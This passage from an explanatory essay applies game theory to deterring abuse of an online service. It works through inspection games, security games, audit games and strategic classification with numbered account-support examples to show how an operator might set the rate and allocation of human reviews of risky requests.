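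The equilibrium also relies on perfectly rational people who deliberately randomize to leave the other side indifferent, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Rauhut and Junker used two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig to test whether real people behave this way.

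The participants first earned money in a quiz. Over the next 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another. Each theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. The other half were inspectors, who could each pay 5 points to check one player and earned 10 if that player had stolen. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a penalty, which was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. One experiment began with the light penalty and the other with the heavy one. In equilibrium, inspectors would check 83% of the time under the light penalty and 20% under the heavy one, and players would steal half the time under both.

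The heavy penalty reduced inspection, but by much less than the theory predicts. It reduced theft by more, although the theory predicts no change in theft. Inspectors still checked too often after the penalty rose, so stealing was a bad bet and players did less of it. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not the perfect strategists the model assumes. Fifteen rounds at each penalty may have been too few for the players to find the equilibrium, and a company that reviews its staffing every quarter has longer to learn. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt the strong form of the paradox, in which penalties have no effect on theft. The results are consistent with the weaker form, in which reduced inspection offsets some of a penalty's effect.

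### What commitment adds

In equilibrium, 2.5% of requests are harmful because the operator reviews requests only while each review is worthwhile. An operator who commits to a review rate keeps reviewing even after that point, and can eliminate harmful requests. This table shows what happens in the example when the operator announces a rate and keeps to it.

| Announced review rate | Adversary's average payoff from a harmful request | Adversary's best response | Operator's average loss per request |
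|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.04 | Send it | 40.64 |
| 25% | 0 | Either | 0.25 or 40.25 |
| 26% | −0.04 | Send nothing harmful | 0.26 |

Without commitment, the operator loses 1.25 per request. If it announces a 26% review rate, it loses 0.26, which is the cost of the reviews. It reviews at almost the same rate in both cases, and the adversary's average payoff is zero in both. The entire improvement comes from no longer having to keep the adversary guessing about whether the operator will go on reviewing.

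At exactly 25%, the adversary is indifferent between the two choices, and the operator's loss may be 0.25 or 40.25. Maschler assumed that an indifferent adversary would do what suits the inspector. He also noted, as von Stengel reports, that an inspector can get almost the same result without relying on this by inspecting slightly more often. Here, reviewing one percentage point above 25% raises the operator's loss by 0.01 per request, while reviewing one point below raises it by about 40.

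An operator who misjudges the adversary's payoffs can easily set the review rate too low without knowing it. If a harmful request is worth 2 to some thieves instead of 1, deterring them takes a rate of about 42%, and an announced 26% will stop only the others. The rate therefore has to be slightly above what would deter the most motivated adversary the operator wants to stop. Stopping every adversary may not be worthwhile. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people differ in how much they lose when caught, and the best single audit rate deters some of them but not others, so remaining abuse doesn't prove that the rate is wrong.

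In the table, every request also comes from someone who would abuse the system if they expected to gain from it, but most users wouldn't. Suppose 1% of requests come from potential abusers. A review then saves 0.4 on average and costs 1, so an operator that hadn't committed to a review rate would never review, all the potential abusers would go ahead, and the loss would be 0.5 per request. Announcing a 26% review rate still reduces the loss to 0.26. But if potential abusers send fewer than about one request in 200, the reviews needed to deter them cost more than the harm they would do.

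The inspector gets to move first because it can announce an inspection rate and, in von Stengel's account, let a roulette wheel or some other verifiable device make each decision. A party with a duty to obey the rules can't openly announce that it will break them 2.5% of the time. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether its staff have looked at patients' records without good reason. It adds an argument from computer security for announcing the rule, which is that a sound audit rule, like a sound cipher, should still work when everyone knows it.

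Full compliance doesn't follow in every model, however. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations in a variant where the inspector moves first. The operator also has to resist cutting reviews once the abuse stops.

In Dresher's game, inspections are limited, so an adversary can wait until they run out. Any review team with a daily quota has the same problem. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to cover two days, and it always catches a violation. The adversary can violate once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 4 if it is caught. If the inspector uses the inspection on the first day, the adversary can violate safely on the second. Otherwise, the inspector will inspect on the second day, so the adversary does not violate and gets 0. If the probability of an inspection on the first day is p, waiting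 is worth p to the adversary and violating at once is worth (1 − p) − 4p. The two are equal when p is one-sixth.

Von Stengel proves that an inspector who commits to such rates gets compliance for as long as any inspections remain. Once they have run out, the adversary violates at every opportunity. If users can tell when reviewers have finished their daily quota, the operator should expect abuse for the rest of the day. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number. A review rate that applies all day likewise keeps reviews from running out.

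### Fewer reviews, heavier penalties

An operator who can commit can review fewer requests without increasing abuse if the penalty is heavier. In the middle band, with 800 requests a day, a loss of 4 requires about 200 reviews, a loss of 49 requires about 20, and a loss of 499 requires about two.

The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade-off between probability and severity in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He aimed to minimise society's total loss from crime, policing and punishment. Catching people requires police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average penalty, society can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and get the same amount of crime for less money. It can keep doing this, so the cheapest policy combines a probability close to zero with an enormous fine. Becker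 thought the saving might explain why England and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

Hardly anyone recommends going that far, and the reasons apply to AI services as well. The most obvious is that people can't pay fines that large. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that Becker's argument pushes the fine up to everything the offender owns, after which any further deterrence has to come from a higher probability of detection. An online operator usually can't take even that much. It can close an account and perhaps keep a deposit, which limits L and therefore sets a minimum review rate needed to deter abuse.

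A harsher penalty can also weaken detection. Polinsky and Shavell mention that juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty is harsh, and that offenders may put more effort into not being caught. A reviewer who knows that a customer will be locked out permanently may likewise let doubtful requests pass. If that halved the detection rate, the operator would need twice as many reviews, which would undo part of the reduction in reviews that the heavier penalty had allowed.

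Reviewers will also wrongly accuse some honest people. Suppose they mistake 1% of harmless requests for harmful ones. With about 200 reviews a day and a penalty of 4, they wrongly punish two people a day, for a total loss of 8 units. With two reviews a day and a penalty of 499, they wrongly punish one person every 50 days, for an average loss of about 10 units a day. By this measure alone, severity looks only slightly worse. It looks worse still if harm grows faster than the penalty, as it does when someone loses an account with ten years of photographs in it rather than an afternoon. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. An operator has the same incentive as the firm to choose harsher bans over more reviewers.

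Punishment can also harm the operator. In Blocki and colleagues' hospital example, heavy fines create a fearful workplace, which hurts the hospital even if no one breaks the rules.

Finally, people may respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. Becker reports that experienced judges commonly believe this, and that two studies of seven serious crimes across US states usually found the same. If it is true, offenders in his model must like risk, and the best policy no longer keeps the chance of conviction near zero. But the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, and both studies date from the 1960s. Becker defines the probability of conviction as convictions divided by offences. If the studies did too, overcounting a state's offences would make crime look higher and conviction look rarer, exaggerating the link between them. Rauhut and Junker cite some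 later field studies that found harsher penalties had an effect and others that didn't.

Under the deterrence formula, raising the review rate deters more than raising the penalty by the same proportion, even when adversaries are indifferent to risk. A caught thief in Becker's model pays the fine but keeps the gain, while an adversary also loses the gain when a reviewer blocks the request. Raising the review rate by 10% makes both losses more likely, so the adversary's expected loss rises by 10%. Raising the penalty by 10% increases only one of the two losses, so the expected loss rises by 8% in the middle band and 5% in the high band, where the blocked gain is half of what a caught adversary loses.

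## How should a limited number of reviews be spread over cases?

A deterrence rate covers one band of cases, but an adversary who finds that band too risky can try another. The operator therefore has to set the rates for all the bands together, from a single pool of reviews. Game theorists study this problem as a security game. A defender with more targets than guards commits to a coverage probability for each target, which is the chance that it is guarded. The attacker observes these probabilities and attacks the target with the best average payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses the general model behind the patrol schedules of several US security agencies.

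In account support, each of the 10,000 daily requests is a target, each review is a guard, and the review rate is the coverage probability.

### Making every band equally unattractive

Suppose that at the current review rates, the adversary's average payoff is 0.5 from a middle-band request and 0.2 from a high-band one. The adversary will choose the middle band, so some high-band reviews could be removed without raising the adversary's best payoff. Moving one of them to the middle band lowers that payoff. The operator can keep moving reviews until the two payoffs are equal, at which point further moves stop helping, or until the high band has no reviews left. Without an adversary, moving reviews between cases led to a fixed threshold because each move gained as much as the one before.

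Call the common payoff u. A request that is worth g to the adversary pays g − r × d × (g + L) on average at review rate r, so the payoff equals u when

r = (g − u) / (d × (g + L))

The operator uses this rate in every band where g is above u. A band where g is below u needs no reviews, since the adversary already prefers to go elsewhere. The operator then lowers u until the reviews run out or u reaches zero. At u = 0, the formula gives the deterrence rate. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, apart from some borderline cases, these rates are the only optimal ones when each guard can cover any single target.

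Deterring abuse in all three bands takes about 599 of the 600 available reviews, with 274 in the low band, 200 in the middle and 125 in the high. A fixed threshold with the same 600 reviews still leaves the adversary a gain of 1.

Suppose half the reviewers are away and the operator has only 300 reviews. The middle band needs 200 × (1 − u) reviews and the high band needs 31.25 × (4 − u). These add up to 300 when u is about 0.108. A low-band request is worth only 0.1, less than u, so the low band gets no reviews. The middle band gets 178, a rate of 22%, and the high band gets 122, a rate of 61%. A threshold would spend 200 reviews on the high band and 100 on the middle, and the adversary would still gain 1.

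| Reviews a day | Low band | Middle band | High band | Adversary's best payoff | Best payoff under a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 0% | 22% | 61% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 600 | 3% | 25% | 62.5% | 0 | 1 |

The first 94 reviews lower the adversary's best payoff from 4 to 1, and the next 208 lower it to 0.1. Removing that last 0.1 takes almost 300 more, because the low band holds 9,000 requests. This last step is also the most sensitive to a bad estimate. If a low-band request is worth 0.11 to thieves instead of 0.1, full deterrence takes 626 reviews, and 600 would leave them a profit of about 0.01. Thieves would probably not spend even a minute preparing a request for that. Still, an operator short of reviewers might do better to protect the low band with automatic checks and reserve human review for the other two bands.

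An operator also has to choose between many brief reviews and fewer thorough ones. The Coast Guard faces a similar choice with its boats. In the model by An and colleagues, a crew can visit more areas briefly or fewer areas for longer, and longer visits are more likely to stop an attack. Deterrence depends only on the review rate multiplied by the detection rate. Suppose a quick review takes half as long as a full one and detects 50% of harmful requests instead of 80%. Full deterrence would then take about 959 quick reviews, which would take as much time as 480 full ones. However, the operator would have to review every request in the high band, and if the detection rate were any lower, even that would not be enough.

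### When the operator's harm differs from the adversary's gain

The formula for the review rates contains the adversary's gain and loss but not the harm to the operator, although the operator presumably wants to guard most closely against whatever would do the most harm. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets. The attacker values all three equally, gaining 1 from an unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing otherwise.

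A cautious defender might guard the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantee the same expected payoff, about 0.55, wherever the attacker goes. But an attacker who sees these probabilities will always go to the third target, where the guard is least likely to be. Under the equalising rule, each target has a guard a third of the time. The defender can then guard the third target very slightly less than the others to draw the attacker there, for an expected payoff of almost 1.

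The operator's harm therefore matters for choosing where to send the adversary once the bands are nearly equal, but it hardly affects the rates themselves. Suppose that under some set of rates, the adversary's best payoff is higher than the minimum the operator could hold it to. The operator could then rearrange its reviews to raise the rates on all of the adversary's favourite targets at once, while keeping them the favourites. The adversary would still attack the same targets, but reviewers would catch more of the attacks, which is an improvement however the harm is distributed.

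Suppose the operator has 300 reviews and loses 50 when a harmful request gets through in the middle band and 20 when one gets through in the high band. Moving one review from the high band to the middle band raises the adversary's payoff in the high band to 0.14 and lowers it in the middle band to 0.10. An adversary who always takes the best option now chooses the high band. The operator's expected loss from the attack is about 10, compared with 41 for an attack in the middle band.

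That is a lot to expect from one review, and it assumes that the adversary knows the rates and acts on a difference of 0.04.

### Adversaries who cannot see the rates

A thief making a first attempt may not know how often people review requests. If the adversary can't observe the review rates, committing to them doesn't influence what the adversary does, and the two sides in effect choose at the same time. An operator might worry that this calls for different rates.

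Korzhyk and colleagues prove that a defender's best rates against an attacker who can observe them are also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the attacker can't observe them. The proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group. The game without observation may have several equilibria, but the defender can't choose the wrong one, because any defender strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another. An operator whose reviews each cover a single request meets the requirement and can use the equalising rates without knowing who has been probing.

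This seems to conflict with the inspection game, in which commitment greatly reduced the operator's loss. The results differ because each review costs money in the inspection game, so an operator without a commitment saves by reviewing less. In a security game, the defender has a fixed number of guards who cost nothing extra to use, so it always uses them all. A review team whose size is fixed for the year therefore gives the operator some of the benefit of a commitment.

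The condition fails when one guard has to cover several targets together. US air marshals, for example, must fly out and back. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender wants the attacker to choose one target, but can guard a second, vulnerable target only by guarding both. If the attacker is watching, the defender guards the pair only half the time, so that the attacker still prefers the first target. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding less often can't influence that choice, so the defender guards the pair all the time.

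It can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once, which is easy for someone with many accounts. In another example, the defender loses 11 from an attack on a sensitive target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. The defender loses 3 from an attack on either of two other targets if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender has one guard and the attacker makes two attacks. If the attacker can see the defender's probabilities, the defender guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, mainly to keep the attacker away from it, and loses 5 in total. If the attacker can't see them, guarding the sensitive target only reduces the loss from an attack on it by 1. In equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded, divides the guard between the other two targets and loses 12.5.

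For some account changes, by the time a person reviews them, the damage is mostly done or the evidence is too thin to judge. Reviewing these changes is worthwhile mainly as a visible deterrent. An operator that relies on deterrence against people with many accounts has a reason to publish its review rates.

### Adversaries who choose imperfectly

Real attackers misjudge risks and act on incomplete information. The quantal response model allows for this by assuming that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an option with payoff U is proportional to e^(λU), where λ measures how closely the choice follows the payoffs. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to choose the best option.

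An and colleagues used this model in the Boston patrol schedule, and to their knowledge no security agency had used it before. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ of 0.5 chooses almost at random and one with λ of 4 nearly always attacks a single target. Coast Guard experts thought real attackers could fall anywhere in this range. An and colleagues chose 1.5 because patrols designed for that value did best on average against simulated attackers from the whole range.

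In their simulations, these patrols also did better across the range than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The advantage grew when the actual coverage of each target differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as could happen if a crew were called away. Equalising leaves many targets tied for the defender's worst result, so a shortfall in coverage at any of them makes that result worse. Patrols designed for an imperfect attacker usually have only one worst target. The simulated attackers all followed the quantal response model, though, so these results show that the schedule tolerates a wrong λ but are little evidence of how terrorists choose. An and colleagues cite other work in which the model predicted the choices of human subjects in security games better than competing models did.

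Account support has the same weakness. With 300 reviews, the adversary's best payoff rises from 0.11 to 0.75 if illness cuts the high-band rate from 61% to 51%.

Quantal response also makes the operator's harm matter much more. Suppose the rates are those above, with one review moved to the middle band, and the adversary always sends something and has a λ of 1.5. This λ is only illustrative, since its value depends on the units of payoff. The adversary's payoffs in the low, middle and high bands are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14. It chooses the high band 35% of the time and each of the others 33%, so the operator's attempt to steer it has hardly any effect. If harm in the low band is 2, the operator's average loss is about 17.7.

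Dividing the 300 reviews differently, with a rate of 27% in the middle band and 42% in the high band, reduces this loss to about 14.4. These rates leave the high band more attractive, so most attacks go there instead of to the middle band, where they would do more harm. Against an adversary who always finds the best option, the loss is about 13.3 with these rates and about 10.3 with the equalising rates. The better plan therefore depends on how well adversaries choose. People who pool what they learn probably choose well, which favours the equalising rates, but an operator should check its plan against both kinds of adversary.

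### Choosing the penalty as well

In a security game the penalty is fixed, but many operators can choose what happens to someone they catch. The audit games of Blocki and colleagues add this choice. The defender can audit one of several targets and sets a punishment between 0 and 1 for anyone it catches. Setting a harsher punishment also causes the defender a loss, which rises in proportion to the punishment.

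In the account support example, the operator's 300 reviews a day are about half of what full deterrence requires if the adversary's loss is 4. Raising the loss to just over 9 would deter abuse in all three bands with the same 300 reviews. This is worth doing if the heavier penalty would burden the operator less than another 300 reviews a day.

Finding the best combination of review rates and punishment is harder than finding the best rates alone. With a fixed punishment, all the conditions are linear, and standard software solves the problem quickly. They stop being linear when the punishment can vary too, because they then contain the product of a review rate and the punishment. The defender's result may rise, fall and rise again as the punishment increases, so a search that stops when the result no longer improves can miss the best punishment. Trying punishments at small, regular steps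 avoids this, but the steps may have to be so small that the search takes impractically long.

Blocki and colleagues get around this with the equalising rule. They prove that at the best solution, except at the extremes, every target either is exactly as attractive to the adversary as the one attacked or gets no audits. Once the targets are sorted by their value to the adversary, only a few patterns are possible, and the researchers' algorithm solves a small problem for each. It can get as close to the best solution as the user asks, and its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of targets. A spreadsheet would be enough for three bands, so the algorithm is more useful to a hospital with many kinds of record to audit.

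### When people differ in what they can fake

A security game has one attacker who can strike anywhere, but a lender faces thousands of applicants, each of whom may be able to falsify some claims but not others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the lender set a separate audit rate for each feature, meaning each piece of information used in the decision.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's loan example, the applicant can overstate their assets or their income instead of earning the credential. Detecting 20% of false asset figures is enough to make the applicant earn the credential rather than lie about assets. Overstating income leaves the applicant 0.3 better off than earning the credential, a gain the paper calls a rent. Since the applicant loses 2 in all when a lie is detected, a detection rate of half the rent deters the lie, which is 15% for income. A lender who audits only the asset figures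 will receive false income figures instead.

If each person can fake only one feature, the lender should spend each additional dollar on the audits where it prevents the most harm. Suppose 1,000 people would fake their assets, with rents spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 500 would fake their income, with rents spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point deters everyone whose rent falls within the next 0.02, which is 40 people for assets and 10 for income. If the two audits cost the same and every lie does equal harm, the lender should start with assets, even though the most tempting lies are about income. It should move on to income once the detection rate on assets reaches 25%, which deters everyone who would fake them.

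More generally, when fewer people have the higher rents, the lender should raise both rates until the last unit of money spent on each feature deters equally valuable lies. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this a water-filling rule. It makes the operator's returns equal because people stay with the feature they can fake, whereas the equalising rule makes payoffs equal for an adversary who can switch between targets. An operator that doesn't know whether its users switch should probably assume they do, since someone who has failed with one story can easily try another.

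A lender may also value catching the liars it fails to deter, which can raise or lower the best audit rate. More audits catch more of the people who still lie, but deterring one more person is worth less, because the lender might have caught that person anyway.

The problem becomes computationally hard when applicants can fake several features and the lender has a hard cap on audits. It can be drawn as a graph in which each feature is a dot and each applicant is a line joining the two features that the applicant can fake. The cap lets the lender audit only a certain number of features heavily enough to deter lies, and an applicant gives up faking only if the lender audits both of their features this heavily. To deter the most applicants, the lender must find the group of that many dots with the most lines between them. This is the densest *k*-subgraph problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that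 nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. Under a common assumption about hard problems, no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result.

The difficulty comes from the overlap and the cap together. The problem becomes easy again if the lender can buy unlimited audits at a fixed price each and measures success only by how many people it deters. With few features, a computer can also check every relevant combination, however many applicants there are. The hardness result therefore matters mainly for a service with hundreds of signals that users can fake, while a service with three bands or ten signals can still find its best rates.

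Auditing also changes which signals belong in the risk score. Without audits, a designer may have to ignore a useful signal because it is easy to fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the designer can use the signal if audits make faking it unprofitable. For example, an account-support operator could give weight to a user's stated reason for changing an address if reviewers check some of those reasons.

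### When many people lie at once

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they claim. One of their examples is a US benefit program that admits only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency audits some claims and penalizes anyone it catches lying. When the same audit rates could lead to several outcomes, the paper assumes that people settle on the one worst for the agency.

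The optimal rates again follow the equalising rule. Audits always detect lies here, so the agency chooses a payoff u from lying and audits each claim at a rate of (payment − u) / penalty, where the penalty includes the lost payment. It doesn't audit claims that pay less than u, because nobody would lie to get so little. People whose honest claims pay less than u will lie, and everyone else tells the truth. The paper's algorithm finds rates as close to optimal as desired, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of claim types.

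In the smallest example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the agency audits the higher claims at rate p, an applicant who qualifies for 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from honesty, so the agency needs a rate just above 25% to deter lying. At that rate its payoff is nearly 1.875. A rate of exactly 25% is risky, as it was in the inspection game, because the agency gets only 0.25 if the indifferent applicants lie.

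When the number of audits is fixed, each additional false claim lowers the chance that any given claim is audited, so lying can become worthwhile if enough other people lie. Suppose there are 1,000 such applicants and the agency can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment, the agency audits 40% of them, and lying isn't worthwhile. If everyone claims the higher payment, the same 200 audits cover only 20% of claims, and lying is worthwhile. Either outcome can persist. The agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the one in which everyone claims the higher payment.

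An AI service is exposed in the same way. Reviewing 200 of 800 middle-band requests is just enough to deter abuse in that band. If another 400 requests arrive there, because of a holiday or someone flooding the service, 200 reviews cover only 17% of them, and a harmful request is worth 0.33 to the adversary. An operator that promises a review rate therefore needs spare reviewers for busy days.

Adjusting review rates to each day's requests may not help. Das and colleagues find that an agency gains nothing by choosing its audit rates after seeing the claims, if auditing has a fixed price and penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. This result assumes that the agency knows how many people truly belong to each type. For an agency that doesn't, they give a method for trying different sets of rates over many rounds and learning which do well. An operator new to a service would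 need something similar.

### Why another calculation gives a square root

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press derived a different rule for dividing scarce screening. He assumed that one person in a large population is a terrorist and that the authorities know each person's probability of being the terrorist. The authorities repeatedly pick people at random for screening and keep no record of whom they have cleared. Press asked which selection probabilities would find the terrorist with the fewest screenings on average.

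If person *i* is the terrorist with probability pᵢ and each screening selects that person with probability qᵢ, the average number of screenings is

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + …

This is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone with nine times another person's risk should get three times the screening.

Suppose one person in a group of 100 is a terrorist, and ten of the 100 are each nine times as likely to be that person as any of the other 90. Random selection takes 100 screenings on average to find the terrorist. Selecting people in proportion to their risk also takes 100, because the authorities waste so many screenings on the same innocent high-risk people. The square-root rule takes 80. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, Press therefore argued that profiling would work better in a weaker form.

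The square-root rule depends on the lack of a record of past screenings. If the authorities could work down a list from the highest risk to the lowest, and always recognised the terrorist, they would need only about 30 screenings in this example. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) compares 16 versions of the search, with and without a list, a record and perfect recognition. When screeners sometimes miss the terrorist, the square-root rule uses the risk divided by the detection rate, so people who are harder to recognise are screened more. The equalising rule also gives more reviews to cases that are harder to judge, whereas a threshold set without regard to adversaries gives them fewer, because reviewing such a case prevents less harm.

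Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport has only one chance to stop a passenger carrying a bomb, so it should minimise the chance that the attacker escapes screening on that trip. The best way to do this is to screen the passengers with the highest risk. In Meng's example, an airport can screen 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes 15% of the time under this threshold policy, about 34% under the square-root rule and 75% under uniform random selection. As the number of checkpoints the attacker must pass increases, the policy that minimises escape approaches uniform selection.

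Meng's argument fits escalation better than Press's, because the system either sends a harmful request to a person before acting on it or acts on it unchecked. But both calculations assume fixed risks. Meng notes that terrorists may game any non-uniform policy, and leaves this out of the mathematics.

Suppose that in past account support records, 0.01% of low-band, 1% of middle-band and 9% of high-band requests were harmful. With 300 reviews, the square-root rule gives review rates of about 1%, 13% and 39%. A thief who knows these rates can gain 1.5 on average from a high-band request, compared with 1 under a fixed threshold and 0.11 under the equalising rule.

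Press's rule suits a different task. Suppose a spammer has taken over one account among thousands and keeps using it. Reviewers can't clear any account for good, because someone might take it over the next day. They can expect many chances to find the spammer, and an account's risk doesn't depend on how often they check it. Reviewers using the square-root rule would then find the account sooner, on average, than if they checked accounts in proportion to their risk.

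## How fast may the chance of review rise with the risk score?

In the account-support example, a thief who wants a lower risk score has to ask for something less valuable. But thieves can often keep the same aim and disguise themselves instead, for instance by renting an internet connection near the victim's home, or by using the account quietly for a week before asking for a new email address. The gain g is then the same at every score, and the operator has to consider how much money or time an adversary needs to lower the score.

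Researchers call this problem strategic classification, and the standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). As in Braverman and Garg's model, people who know the rule can spend resources to change their features, but the decision-maker wants to judge them by their original features. For example, a school might use the number of books in a child's home to help decide admissions, because it predicts how well the child will do at school. Parents who know this will buy books they don't plan to read if the books cost less than a place at the school is worth to them.

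The school can allow for this by requiring more books. Suppose a place is worth the price of 50 books to a family, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100. If it requires 150, families with more than 100 will buy the rest, and families with fewer won't. The school admits the children it wanted, but many families have bought books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues give a method for learning a nearly optimal fixed rule from past cases. It works when each state has a set cost, however a person reaches it, as with owning a given number of books. They prove that for disguise costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer there who removes a link to malicious software also defeats the purpose of the message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there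 was little gaming and the assumed costs were far from the true ones.

These rules are all fixed. An operator who can set a review rate could instead raise it so gradually with the risk score that disguising an input to lower its score is never worth the effort.

### The slope condition

Suppose it costs the adversary k to lower a risk score by 1, and smaller changes cost proportionally less. Write r(s) for the review rate at score s. An undisguised request with score s is worth g − r(s) × d × (g + L) on average. Disguising it as a request with a lower score t adds (r(s) − r(t)) × d × (g + L) to this and costs k × (s − t). The disguise therefore doesn't pay if

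r(s) − r(t) ≤ k × (s − t) / (d × (g + L))

The review rate may rise by at most k / (d × (g + L)) per unit of score, a limit called a Lipschitz condition.

With the middle band's gain of 1, a loss of 4, a detection rate of 0.8 and a k of 10, d × (g + L) is 4 and the steepest safe slope is 2.5, or 25 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. The chance of review must therefore rise from 0 to 100% over at least 0.4 of the score, for example between 0.5 and 0.9. The adversary is indifferent at this slope, so the operator should stay slightly below it.

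A fixed threshold violates the condition however difficult disguise is, because the review rate jumps from 0 to 100%. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. An adversary whose request scores 0.85 can give up 0.5 to lower the score to 0.8, where the request is sure to succeed. An adversary at 0.95 would have to give up 1.5 to gain 1, so it doesn't try. Disguise stops being worthwhile at a score of 0.9. The table compares this threshold with a review rate that starts to rise at 0.8 with a slope of 2.5.

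| Score before disguise | What the adversary does under the threshold | Review rate under the gradual rise | Adversary's payoff under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | Pays 0.2 for a disguise | 5% | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | Pays 0.5 for a disguise | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.88 | Pays 0.8 for a disguise | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.92 | Gives up | 30% | 0 |

The payoffs are the same because attackers lose as much from the risk of being caught under the gradual rise as they lose from disguising their requests under the threshold. The operator's results differ. Under the threshold, reviewers never see the harmful requests whose scores started between 0.8 and 0.9. Under the gradual rise, if these requests are spread evenly over that range, reviewers see an eighth of them and catch a tenth. Reviewers also read only an eighth of the honest requests in that range, while under the threshold they read all of them.

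The threshold does much better against people who don't know the rule. Someone who sends an undisguised harmful request that scores 0.85 has an 80% chance of being caught under the threshold and a 10% chance under the gradual rise. An operator whose adversaries rarely adapt would therefore catch fewer harmful requests after switching to the gradual rise.

Suppose the operator wants to deter everyone whose request would score 0.8 or more without a disguise. With a fixed threshold, the operator has to lower it to about 0.7, just as the school had to raise its bar. If 400 honest requests a day score between 0.7 and 0.8, reviewers must read them all. If the review rate instead rises from 0 at 0.7 to 25% at 0.8, it deters the same people with about 50 reviews a day in that range.

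Once the review rate passes the deterrence rate, 25% in this example, its slope no longer matters for adversaries who can give up, so the operator may hold it there or jump straight to 100%. The full span of 0.4 is needed only against someone who will send the request whatever the odds. The distance needed to reach the deterrence rate is g / k, or 0.1 here, and doesn't depend on the penalty or the reviewers. For example, raising the loss from 4 to 9 halves the safe slope, because adversaries become keener to avoid review, but it also halves the deterrence rate.

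The cost of disguise, k, matters much more. If k is 1 instead of 10, the review rate can reach only 25% at the highest score. If disguise is free, adversaries can have any score they like, and the only safe policy is to review everyone at the same rate. The relevant k is the lowest among the people the operator wants to deter, and it may fall over time, since a thief who finds a story that works can sell it to others.

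Costs are rarely proportional to the change in score, either. A single edit might cost 0.5 and lower the score by anything up to 0.3. In general, the difference between the review rates at two scores may not exceed the cost of moving from one score to the other, divided by d × (g + L). In this example, the rate could rise by at most 12.5 percentage points over any 0.3 range of scores.

Thieves can exploit review rates set band by band at each boundary. If the rate jumps from 3% to 25% between the low and middle bands, a thief who wants the same thing on both sides gains about 0.88 by crossing into the low band. Any such thief whose risk score is less than about 0.09 above the boundary will use a disguise to get below it. The operator can avoid this by raising the rate gradually across the boundary.

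All of this assumes that adversaries know the review rates. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that work on strategic classification generally assumes people know the rule exactly. People who have to guess may disguise too much or too little, at least until they have pooled the results of enough attempts.

### What disguise costs honest people

Honest users also dislike review, because it makes them wait. Suppose avoiding a review is worth 0.5 to an honest customer who faces the same disguise cost of 10. With a threshold at 0.8, customers who score up to 0.05 above it will rewrite their requests or gather unnecessary evidence. They have no reason to do so if the chance of review rises gradually, with a slope below 20.

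Braverman and Garg study rules that accept each person with a probability that depends on a single feature, such as a test score. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the average effort that qualified people put into changing that feature.

In one example, the feature runs from 1 to 100, and people with at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising the feature by one point takes effort equivalent to a third of that, so people will raise it by two points for certain acceptance but not by three. If the threshold is 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 raise their feature to 50 and are accepted. Moving the threshold to 52 makes every decision correct, because someone at 49 would have to gain three points. But people at 50 and 51 now have to raise their feature to 52, although the decision-maker could already see that they were qualified.

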